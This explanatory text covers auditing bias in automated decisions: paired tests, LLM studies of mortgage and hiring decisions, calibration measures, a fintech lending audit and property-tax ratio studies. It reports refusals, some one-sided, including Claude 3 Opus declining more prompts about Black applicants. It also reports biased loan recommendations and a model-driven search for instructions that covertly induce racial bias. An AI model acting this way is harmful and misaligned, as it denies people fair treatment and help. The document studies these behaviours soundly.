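Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate taxpayers' race and then allow for the many other ways their returns differed. An auditor who can choose a system's inputs can avoid both steps by writing two versions of one case that differ only in an attribute that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a loan application, and submitting both. If the decisions differ, the cause is either that attribute or randomness in the system.

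The auditor doesn't need to know the correct decision, because it is the same for both versions. If s_A and s_B are the system's decisions on the two versions and t is the correct decision, the difference between their signed errors is

(s_A − t) − (s_B − t) = s_A − s_B

The average of this difference over many pairs is the lean between groups A and B, for cases like those tested.

### From job applications to AI systems

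Social scientists have long used this design to study discrimination by employers. In one of the best-known experiments, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names associated with Black or white Americans and compared the responses. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to language models by giving them identical résumés under male and female names.

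An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so experimenters often send similar résumés and assign the names at random. The other differences between the résumés average out over many applications, but they add noise. An auditor can give an AI system the same application twice, changing only the name. If the auditor clears the system's memory in between, the first version can't affect the decision on the second.

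### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 loan applications to a system, each in a version for group A and a version for group B.

| | B version approved | B version denied |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 1,370 | 60 |
| A version denied | 30 | 540 |

The system approves 71.5% of the A versions and 70% of the B versions, a lean of 1.5 points against group B. The whole gap comes from the 90 pairs in which the decisions differ. McNemar's test, the paired version of the sign test, checks whether flips in the two directions are equally common:

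z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

If they were, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

If the auditor had instead compared 2,000 applications from group A with 2,000 unrelated applications from group B and found the same two approval rates, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points and z would be about 1.0. Most of the variation in loan decisions comes from income, debts and credit history, and pairing removes it because both versions of an application share those details. Without pairing, reaching a z of 3.2 would require about 18,700 applications from each group.

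McNemar's test ignores the 1,910 pairs in which the decisions agree, so z doesn't measure the size of the lean. Sixty flips in one direction and thirty in the other would give the same z in a test of 200,000 pairs, where the lean would be only 0.015 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the lean runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points. For a million applicants like these, the system would approve between 6,000 and 24,000 fewer if they belonged to group B than if they belonged to group A.

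Some audits report the flip rate, the share of pairs that receive different decisions, which is 4.5% here. Like gross error, the flip rate ignores direction. A system with 45 flips in each direction would have the same flip rate but no directional bias, although its decisions would still depend on something irrelevant or on chance.

### Small gaps at large employers

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters used the older form of the design, sending 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The experimenters also randomised other details, including sex, age and work history.

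Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other details, the gap was 2.1 points, or about one lost contact for every 48 applications with a Black name. An employer might ignore an application for many reasons, so no single decision reveals the gap. Over the whole experiment, the gap adds up to nearly 900 lost contacts, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is below 10⁻³².

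Finding the responsible companies is harder. Kline and colleagues aimed to send each company 1,000 applications, and a simple comparison of 500 unrelated applications from each group would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the average gap. They got more precise estimates by sending each job applications from both groups and by sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, which averaged out the habits of individual managers. After correcting for testing 108 companies at once, they identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, with an expected false-discovery rate of at most 5%. These 23 companies make up about a fifth of the total but account for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

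Men and women were about equally likely to hear back across all companies, but this average hid gaps in opposite directions. The gender gap at individual companies was about as likely to favour men as women, and its standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for the racial gap. Even so, the same correction identified only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. The method uses the estimated share of companies that discriminate as part of the evidence about each one, and that share was lower for gender than for race.

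Screening software probably doesn't explain the differences between companies, because the gaps were similar whichever vendor ran a company's hiring website. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that how a company organises hiring affects the gap.

### Mortgage decisions and the way race is signalled

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to mortgage lending. The researchers took 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores with two races, for a total of 6,000. For each version, GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, the researchers removed the applicant's stated race and signalled it through a name or a city instead.

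| Signal of race | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the application | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Applicant's city | Not significant | 0.06 |

All the gaps disadvantaged Black applicants or mostly Black cities. Stating that an applicant was Black had about the same effect on approval as cutting a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. When names signaled race instead, the approval gap was less than a sixth as large. Lenders are unlikely to give a model the applicant's race but may well give it a name, so the smaller figure is the better guide to directional bias in actual use.

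A name can also suggest social class or age, so race may not explain a gap between names. Auditors can check this by using many names for each group. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no detectable differences in contact rates among first names within a combination. So employers seem to have responded mainly to the race and sex that the names conveyed.

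The lean also depends on which applications the auditor chooses. In the experiment with stated race, the approval gap was 8.5 points at an average credit score but 13.3 points at a score about 60 points lower. Strong applications produce fewer flips because the model is more likely to approve both versions. The smaller of two Llama 3 models approved every application, so its approval gap was zero. It still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, as did all eight models in the study. An auditor who recorded only approvals would have missed the difference in rates.

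These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England report a different result for Google's Gemma-3-12B, a newer and smaller model. They created 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The model approved 27.27% of the white-named versions and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name (McNemar's test, p = 0.83).

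The 95% interval for the lean runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black-named applicants to about 0.75 points against them. This excludes a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found with names. But many of the synthetic applications had very low credit scores, and the model would deny those under any name. If half the pairs were certain denials, the lean among the others would be twice the measured figure, with an interval twice as wide. To measure the lean for actual applicants, an auditor has to test applications that resemble real ones or weight the results to match.

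### A race signal inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined how Gemma processed the paired applications. Each of the model's 48 layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the activations for the white-named version from those for the Black-named version and averaged the differences over all pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The model therefore represented a difference between the two sets of names through almost all of its layers, although its decisions barely reflected it.

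To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model processed an application, a technique called activation steering. They started with 32 white-named applications that the model had approved. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers turned nearly all 32 into denials. When they took the difference from a late layer and added it at a middle layer, 10 times the difference was enough to turn all 32 into denials.

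Control pairs support the idea that the signal concerns race. The difference computed from pairs with two white names or two Black names was much smaller and flipped far fewer decisions.

The effect was lopsided, since pushing denied Black-named applications in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a hidden directional bias, but denials may be harder to reverse in general, since steering rarely turned denied white-named applications into approvals either. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering had the most effect on Black-named applications instead. Because steering used multiples of 10 to 40, it shows what the signal could do if something greatly amplified it. In the paired decisions, where the signal was at its normal strength, it had almost no effect.

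Changing the instructions can provide some of that amplification. The researchers had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. They then tested the best result of each of four searches on 500 new pairs. The most effective instructions told Gemma to consider the applicant's "social credibility", including name and region, and it approved 37.6% of white-named applications and 10.0% of Black-named ones. Another set mentioned neither race nor names and produced approval rates of 15.6% and 7.8%. With the weakest set, the gap was under 2 percentage points. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often a lender's ordinary instructions would create a directional bias. But they do show that the results of a paired test on one set of instructions may not hold for another, and that a lender should repeat the test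 whenever it changes them.

### Hiring decisions in context

Instructions can also reduce directional bias, though not reliably. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-language résumés, in the standard Japanese format, for jobs at Japanese companies. All five favoured women, as models had in earlier studies set in Western countries. They still favoured women when given a similar instruction, to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The preference was slightly stronger for jobs in finance than in healthcare.

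How the decision is organised may make more difference. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees in which copies of a language model play roles such as recruiter and head of engineering. The copies assess each candidate separately, argue if they disagree, and vote. The researchers took real CVs, held experience and skills constant, and varied details such as names, age, career gaps, universities and hobbies. Signs of social background, such as a university's prestige, affected judgments of ability under some committee setups but not others.

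Hire rates were fairly balanced overall, and a career gap didn't greatly change who got the job. But it made committee members more suspicious in their private assessments and more likely to request a sceptical investigation. Zhao and colleagues calculate that signs of unequal treatment were 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong in the process as in the outcomes. That ratio is hard to interpret because it combines measures on different scales and uses the two strongest signals in each category. Some of the measures also rely on keyword searches, and nobody carried out the requested investigations. Even so, a candidate who faces more suspicion might fare worse under a stricter hiring standard, which a test of outcomes under the current standard wouldn't reveal.

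Most employers would agree that an applicant's name shouldn't matter, but some would defend asking about a two-year career gap. A paired test measures the effect of the gap, but whether that effect is an error depends on the employer's policy.

Bias in an AI recommendation can affect the final decision even when a person makes it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the AI's bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

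### Control pairs

Paired tests of written answers are harder to interpret than tests of approvals and denials, because two long answers to the same question always differ somewhat. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a study of how language models discuss international conflicts. Each pair of prompts describes the same violation of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, but swaps the attacking and attacked countries. The model classifies the act, rates its severity, or argues for one side.

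Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares the two answers and scores how unequally they treat the countries. The score, from 0 to 15, covers wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. It measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so random differences between answers raise it instead of cancelling out.

The study therefore includes control pairs, which measure how much answers vary when the attribute under test is absent or should have little effect. Of the 5,600 pairs, 4,200 involve countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other 1,400 involve fictional countries or peaceful neighbours such as France and Germany. As a further check, Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line in a subset of prompts and kept the countries the same.

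| Change to the prompt | Countries in conflict or tension | Fictional or peaceful countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line reworded | 2.54 | 2.25 |
| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Difference | 1.24 | 0.57 |

About two thirds of the apparent bias in conflict cases, 2.54 points out of 3.78, appears even when the countries stay the same. Without the controls, a reader might attribute all of the bias to politics. The remaining 1.24 points are too large a difference to be chance, and all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control countries. The gap between the two sets of countries ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

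For approvals and denials, McNemar's test already allows for random flips, because they are equally likely in both directions. Control pairs can still reveal systematic effects unrelated to the attribute. When a pair of answers about the invented countries Aurelia and Ferrum favoured one side, it favoured Aurelia 76% of the time. Neither country has a history, so the models or the judge may have responded to the sound of the names.

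Abboud and colleagues also recorded which country each pair favoured, to find the direction of the bias. Among pairs with a clear direction, 86% of those about Russia and Ukraine favoured Ukraine, and 89% of those about North and South Korea favoured the South. Some of this may come from the judge. When the researchers hid the countries' names from it in a smaller sample, the share favouring South Korea fell from 84% to 65%. Hiding the names may have removed either a bias in the judge or information the judge needed, and the experiment doesn't show which.

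### One-sided refusals

A model can also treat two groups differently by answering for only one of them. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not the other in 22.3% of conflict and tension pairs, for example by objecting that the events hadn't happened. Excluding all pairs with a rejected premise lowered its average score from 4.96 to 3.27. An auditor who routinely discards incomplete pairs would therefore remove much of the unequal treatment from the results.

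The model may question only one version because it finds an attack in that direction less plausible, not because it prefers one country. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the stated facts, scores fell for the three models with the most one-sided rejections. Even if plausibility explains the objections, a user who asked about the less plausible version would get a less useful answer.

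Refusing both versions of a pair lowers the score. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score in the study, partly because it refused about a fifth of the prompts and usually refused both versions. To avoid rewarding such refusals, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores helpfulness separately from balance. A model that hedges on everything does well on balance but badly on helpfulness. The paper compares answers about counterpart topics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. These pairs are less closely matched than those in *Poli-Bias*, because opposing political topics differ in substance and a different answer may sometimes be justified.

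A model's refusals can matter more than its decisions in lending too. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. This gap of about 26 points was larger than the 9.8-point approval gap among the prompts it answered. An applicant whose file gets no recommendation may face a delay or a denial, so an auditor should record refusal as a separate outcome and count one-sided refusals in each direction, as for any other flip.

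### When neither version reveals the error

A flip shows that at least one of the two decisions was wrong, but not which one. In the example with 2,000 pairs, the system may have wrongly denied loans to members of group B or wrongly granted them to members of group A. A lender would fix the first error by approving more people and the second by approving fewer.

A third version that omits the attribute can help show which group the model treats differently. When Bowen and colleagues left out race, GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants slightly worse than those identified as white or Asian, and considerably better than those identified as Black. Most of the gap therefore came from harsher treatment of Black applicants. Judging whether the decisions made without race were correct requires outside evidence, such as repayment records. In a separate sample of 1,000 real loans, the researchers found no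 significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. Yet when they disclosed borrowers' race, the models recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers, even after adjustment for credit quality. That suggests the higher rates were the mistake, although the sample includes only loans that lenders had approved.

Paired tests also can't detect an error that affects both versions equally. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that a version of Gemma that its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions approved every mortgage application regardless of credit risk. It would pass any paired test of approvals with a lean of zero. System B from the claims example would also pass if it overpaid every group equally, so an operator still needs a random audit to measure the overall lean.

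### Flagging individual decisions, and the proxies that remain

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) turns the paired test into a check on each candidate. The audit runs a candidate's file through the scoring system twice, the second time with protected attributes and their listed proxies set to a common baseline, which is meant to be the favoured group. The signed shift is

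shift = actual score − score with the baseline values

A negative shift means the attributes lowered the candidate's score. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In one example, a candidate scored 28 and was unsuccessful, but would have scored 66 and advanced with the baseline values.

For each flag, changing only the listed attributes is guaranteed to change this system's decision. The audit's explanation of the flag has no such guarantee, because it comes from a simpler model of the scoring system. In the example, the three attributes the explanation names account for about 22 of the 38 points. A flag also doesn't establish that the candidate deserved to advance or that the employer broke the law.

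The audit also needs to record which way each flagged decision would change. In a test on US census data, with high income as a proxy for success in a job application, the audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that would have become successes. The other 7.1% must have been successes that would have become rejections, so a count of flags alone would greatly overstate the number of people harmed. The scoring model was a logistic regression, in which switching every attribute to its more favourable value can only raise a score. The baseline therefore can't have been the more favourable value for every attribute, and the size and sign of the shifts depend partly on the choice of baseline.

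The audit misses any proxy not on the list. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites work by Raghavan and colleagues showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude protected attributes. In the census test, women advanced at 8% of the rate for men before any correction. Reversing every flagged decision raised this to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which the audit treats as legitimate qualifications. These figures come from a model that the study's author trained on old data, so they don't estimate the gap in any real hiring system.

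Adding education to the list would capture more of the gap, but the two versions would then differ in something employers may properly consider, so the correct decision might differ too. Paired inputs therefore work best for testing whether a system responds to a particular signal, and they can miss large disparities that arise in other ways. For example, changing only a taxpayer's race would never have changed which returns the IRS selected, despite the large racial gap in its audit rates.

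## Comparing predictions with outcomes in lending and property valuation

A paired test can show that a system treats two groups differently, but not which treatment was right. In lending and property valuation, later events help answer that question. An auditor can compare a lending decision with whether the borrower repaid, and a valuation with the price the house sold for. These outcomes replace the reviewer's judgment as the reference answer, but they exist only for loans that were made and houses that sold.

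### Signed calibration error

Many automated decisions start from a predicted number, such as a 12% chance that a borrower will default. One loan can't show whether 12% was right, but 1,000 loans with that prediction should produce about 120 defaults. A model is calibrated if its predictions match average outcomes in this way. The size and direction of any mismatch is

signed calibration error = average prediction − average outcome

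This is the lean, with the later outcome as the reference answer. For default risk, a positive value means that the model predicted more defaults than occurred. An auditor can calculate it for all loans, for a score band (loans with similar predictions) or for one group of borrowers.

The more common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives the standard formula, which sorts N cases into bands by predicted probability, with n_m cases in band m:

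ECE = sum over bands of (n_m / N) × |average prediction − average outcome|

According to the paper, ECE ignores the direction of the error in each band. The table shows the consequence for three invented models, each with 10,000 loans split equally among four bands.

| Predicted default rate | Actual rate, model 1 | Actual rate, model 2 | Actual rate, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
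| 8% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 12% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| **ECE (points)** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Signed calibration error (points)** | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Each model predicts 1,100 defaults. The lender using model 1 has 1,300 defaults, and the lender using model 2 has 900. If a default costs $5,000, the first lender loses $1 million more than it planned and the second loses $1 million less. Model 3 predicts the total correctly, but it underestimates risk for the safer half of borrowers and overestimates it for the riskier half.

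*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) both obtain a signed measure by removing the absolute values from ECE. They subtract the prediction from the outcome, so their signs are the reverse of those in the table. The signed measure is never larger in magnitude than ECE, and it is smaller whenever some bands err upward and others downward. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* therefore reports both measures, although they were usually close in magnitude in its experiments because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

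*V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an over-confident part and an under-confident part, which add up to the whole. Confidence here refers to whichever answer the model considers more likely, so an over-confident model may have predicted too low or too high a risk. For example, a predicted 10% default risk means 90% confidence in repayment. If 13% of such borrowers default, the model was over-confident and its default prediction was too low. For claims with a predicted 70% chance of fraud, over-confidence means that the fraud prediction was too high. To work out how far a total is off, an auditor needs the sign of the error in the predicted probability itself.

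With 2,500 loans in each band, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about half a point, because taking absolute values makes every deviation positive. The model's signed calibration error would average zero, with a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Both measures, like the overall lean, can be zero even when a model overestimates for one group and underestimates for another, because these errors can cancel out within every band. An auditor therefore has to calculate the signed error for each group separately.

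### Why comparing default rates can mislead

Outside auditors rarely have a lender's predictions, so they often compare outcomes alone, using the outcome test that the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If borrowers from one group repay more often than others, the lender may have approved only the safest applicants from that group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why this inference can fail. A group's repayment rate is an average over everyone the lender approved in that group, including people far from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups even when the cut-off is the same.

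Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and approves anyone with a default risk of 10% or less. In group A, it approves 800 people with a 2% risk and 200 with an 8% risk. In group B, it approves 200 with a 2% risk and 800 with an 8% risk. The default rates are 3.2% for group A and 6.8% for group B. An outcome test would suggest that the lender was lenient with group B, although it applied the same cut-off to everyone and its signed calibration error is zero for both groups.

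A lender can also treat two groups unequally even when their default rates are equal. If the lender approves group A applicants with up to a 10% risk of default, and half of those approved have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, the group's default rate is 5%. If it approves group B only up to a 6% risk, and all the applicants below that level have a 5% risk, that group's default rate is also 5%. The signed calibration error is again zero for both groups because the lender estimated risk correctly. An auditor has to examine the stricter cut-off for group B separately, because calibration tests only the predictions.

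*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. The combined test indicates discrimination against a group only if that group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. In the paper's illustration, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other. The outcome test wrongly indicates that the lender held the first group to a stricter standard. The combined test gives insufficient evidence of discrimination, because the first group also has the higher approval rate.

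A lender that holds a group to the same standard as others, or a looser one, can't produce both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate for that group, provided the group's share of applicants only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of repayment rises. The combined test relies on this fact. If the group's applicants are generally safer, their approval rate won't be lower, and if they are generally riskier, those who get loans won't repay at a higher rate.

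The condition can fail if the lender finds it much easier to tell good risks from bad in one group. In a second illustration, a lender applies the same 50% cut-off to both groups and approves 38% of one and 50% of the other. Their repayment rates are 67% and 62% respectively, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data from online lending, law-school students, criminal defendants and police stops, and found it held approximately in all four. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

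The combined test shows the direction of a double standard but not its size. If a lender also sets an individual interest rate for each loan, an auditor can measure the size of a pricing gap by comparing profits.

### The fintech audit

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The paper's main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every repayment and all the information that the platform's risk model used. The model doesn't use race or gender, so a paired test that changed only an applicant's race would show no directional bias, unlike the tests in which language models penalised mortgage applicants described as Black.

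The audit compares the lender's average return on loans to each group. If a lender estimates risk correctly and charges each borrower accordingly, loans to risky and safe borrowers should earn the same return on average, because higher interest makes up for more defaults. If loans to one group earned a higher return than loans to another, the lender charged the first group too much for its risk relative to the second.

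Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, loses everything on a default and wants a return of 8%. A borrower with a 10% default risk has to pay 20% interest, because 0.9 × $1,200 is $1,080. If such borrowers default 13% of the time, the lender gets back $1,044 per loan on average, a return of 4.4% instead of the 8% it wanted. If they default 8% of the time, it gets back $1,104, a return of 10.4%.

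The researchers pooled the monthly payments to and from each group and calculated the annualised internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate charged (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3%–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3%–8.8% |
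| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3%–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to the other racial groups, and less on loans to men than on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore received favourable prices relative to their risk. Men's default rate was 1.3 percentage points higher than women's, but their interest rate was only 0.1 points higher. Black borrowers' default rate was one percentage point higher than Hispanic borrowers', and they paid slightly less interest. The gap between men and women amounts to about $80 a year on a $10,000 balance.

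#### Ruling out other explanations

Risk aversion does not explain the lender's lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. A risk-averse lender demands extra profit from risky borrowers and accepts less from safe ones, and this lender does set higher target returns for riskier loans. But Black borrowers and men were among the groups whose loans lost the largest share of principal, and the lender's target returns for them were also among the highest. Risk aversion should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than others.

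The gaps might also arise because Black borrowers and men compare offers more carefully and accept only good ones. Coots and colleagues used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they asked for, and the gaps remained. This evidence is weaker because the estimates come from people who took out loans and may not hold for those who turned them down.

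The best-supported explanation is miscalibration. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, again without race or gender. Their model noticeably underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It slightly overestimated the risk for women and was well calibrated for men. The lender's own prices also support miscalibration. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. A regulator could repeat this comparison without access to the lender's model, since it needs only interest rates, defaults and estimates of borrowers' race and gender.

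Miscalibration may not account for the whole gap. A lender might also charge more to groups it expects to accept higher prices, which would raise its returns on them. The profit test would detect this too, but the lender would have to correct it by changing its pricing strategy rather than its risk model.

#### A correction the law forbids

A second model that also used estimated race and gender was well calibrated for every group. Its AUC, the usual measure of a risk model's quality, was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the first model. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A developer who compared the two models on AUC would have almost no reason to prefer the one without directional bias between groups.

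The corrected model would lower approval rates by about 3 points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raise them by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

US fair-lending law prohibits this correction, because a lender may not use race or gender in its decisions. Coots and colleagues think the uncorrected model may also be unlawful, since courts have accepted only differences in creditworthiness as a justification for group gaps in loan terms. No court had yet applied that principle to prices set by an algorithm. The lender could look for other information that removes the miscalibration, but the researchers don't know what information would do this. The model may be missing differences in the social networks that help some people through a financial emergency, which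 a lender can't easily measure.

#### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers pricing but not approval, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass. The audit's main results also come only from funded loans, so it has the selective-labels problem.

The platform inferred borrowers' race and gender, mainly from their names. It couldn't assign a race to 15% of borrowers or a gender to 17%. The results were similar when the researchers gave each person a single most likely label instead of probabilities, but errors in the labels may still make the measured gaps smaller than the real ones.

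These results also come from one lender, and borrowers repaid most of the loans during the pandemic, when defaults may have followed unusual patterns. Other studies that Coots and colleagues cite found that credit scores underestimate the risk of Black borrowers and overestimate that of female subprime borrowers. The pattern is therefore less likely to be unique to this platform, though its size could differ elsewhere.

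### Separate tests for spread and direction in property tax

Local governments in the US tax homes on their assessed value, which officials usually estimate with a statistical model. Assessors check these estimates against sale prices in ratio studies. The ratio for a home is its assessed value divided by its sale price, so a home assessed at $220,000 that sells for $200,000 has a ratio of 1.10. Differences in this ratio between homes matter more than a typical ratio below 1 across a county, because they determine each owner's share of the tax. A county with a low typical ratio can raise the same money with a higher tax rate.

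The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) recommends separate tests for the overall level, the spread and the direction of these differences. The accepted ranges below come from *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2024), a copy of the IAAO's 2013 rules.

| Measure | What it tests | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | Overall level | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Coefficient of dispersion (COD) | Spread | 5 to 15 for most houses |
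| Price-related differential (PRD) | Direction by price | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Price-related bias (PRB) | Direction by price | −0.05 to +0.05 |

The spread measure is

COD = 100 × average of |ratio − median ratio| / median ratio

Like ECE, the average absolute deviation ignores the direction of errors. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Ratio Studies* (2012), a summary of training for assessors, explains that the direction of each difference "is unimportant" in this measure.

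The price-related differential restores the direction. It is

PRD = mean ratio / weighted mean ratio

where the weighted mean ratio is the total assessed value divided by the total of the sale prices. The mean counts every home equally and the weighted mean counts every dollar equally. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, the weighted mean is lower and the PRD rises above 1. Assessors call such a pattern regressive.

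Price-related bias (PRB) is the slope of a regression. For each home, the assessor calculates how far the ratio of assessed value to sale price is from the median ratio, as a fraction of the median, and regresses this on the base-2 logarithm of the home's value. A PRB of −0.045 means that ratios fall by 4.5% each time value doubles. Since neither the sale price nor the assessed value is a perfect measure of value, the regression uses the average of the two, after dividing the assessed value by the median ratio.

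In this example, two counties each have five sales, with the same prices and the same five ratios in a different order.

| | County 1 | County 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, $100,000 home | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| Ratio, $150,000 home | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Ratio, $250,000 home | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ratio, $400,000 home | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Ratio, $800,000 home | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Median and mean ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COD | 7.2 | 7.2 |
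| PRD | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| PRB | −0.085 | +0.010 |

Both counties pass the tests for level and spread, but County 1 fails both tests for direction. If County 1 had only these homes and needed to raise a fixed amount of tax, the owner of the $100,000 home would pay 19% more than under accurate assessments, and the owner of the $800,000 home would pay 7% less.

A low COD can be a warning sign. The IAAO warns that a figure below 5 may mean that officials have reassessed homes after they sold, using the sale price. This practice, called sales chasing, makes the ratios of sold homes nearly perfect without correcting the errors on unsold homes.

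### Evidence that cheap homes carry too much of the tax

In practice, assessments often pass tests of spread but fail tests of directional bias. The Texas Comptroller's *2025 Appraisal District Ratio Study* (2026) reports on 88 ratios for one category of rural property in Colorado County, Texas. The median ratio was 1.00 and the COD was 11.5, but the PRD was 1.06.

*2025 Ratio Study* (Dornfest, 2026) reports Idaho's statewide results on both tests for 132 combinations of county and property type, covering 28,800 sales. Only 9.8% of the combinations failed the test for spread, while 43.2% failed the PRD test. For vacant residential land, the PRD was above the accepted range in 21 of the 38 counties listed and below it in only one, a much more one-sided split than chance alone would produce.

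The largest study, Berry's *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021), uses millions of home sales from across the US. Within a typical jurisdiction, homes in the bottom tenth by sale price were assessed at about twice as high a share of their sale price as homes in the top tenth. A University of Chicago summary of his research, *Property tax burdens fall on nation's lowest-income homeowners, study finds*, reports that the effective tax rate on the cheapest tenth of homes was more than double the rate on the most expensive tenth.

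### When noise in sale prices looks like over-assessment

These results rely on treating the sale price as the home's true value, but a hurried seller may accept too little and an eager buyer may pay too much. Suppose an assessor values 100 similar-looking houses at $300,000 each. If fifty sell for $270,000 and fifty for $330,000, the ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the cheaper houses appear over-assessed.

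If all 100 houses are worth $300,000 and their prices differ only by luck, every assessment is correct. Sorting the houses by price put those that sold below their value in the cheap group and those that sold above it in the expensive group. If instead the cheaper fifty have damp walls that the assessor's model doesn't account for, those houses are over-assessed by 11% and their owners pay too much tax. The assessments and prices are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them alone can show which explanation is right.

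Lending audits mostly avoid this problem because they group loans by predicted risk and then look at outcomes. Sorting homes by sale price, however, groups them by outcome. If an auditor grouped loans by whether the borrower defaulted, even a perfect model would appear to underestimate the risk of every loan that defaulted.

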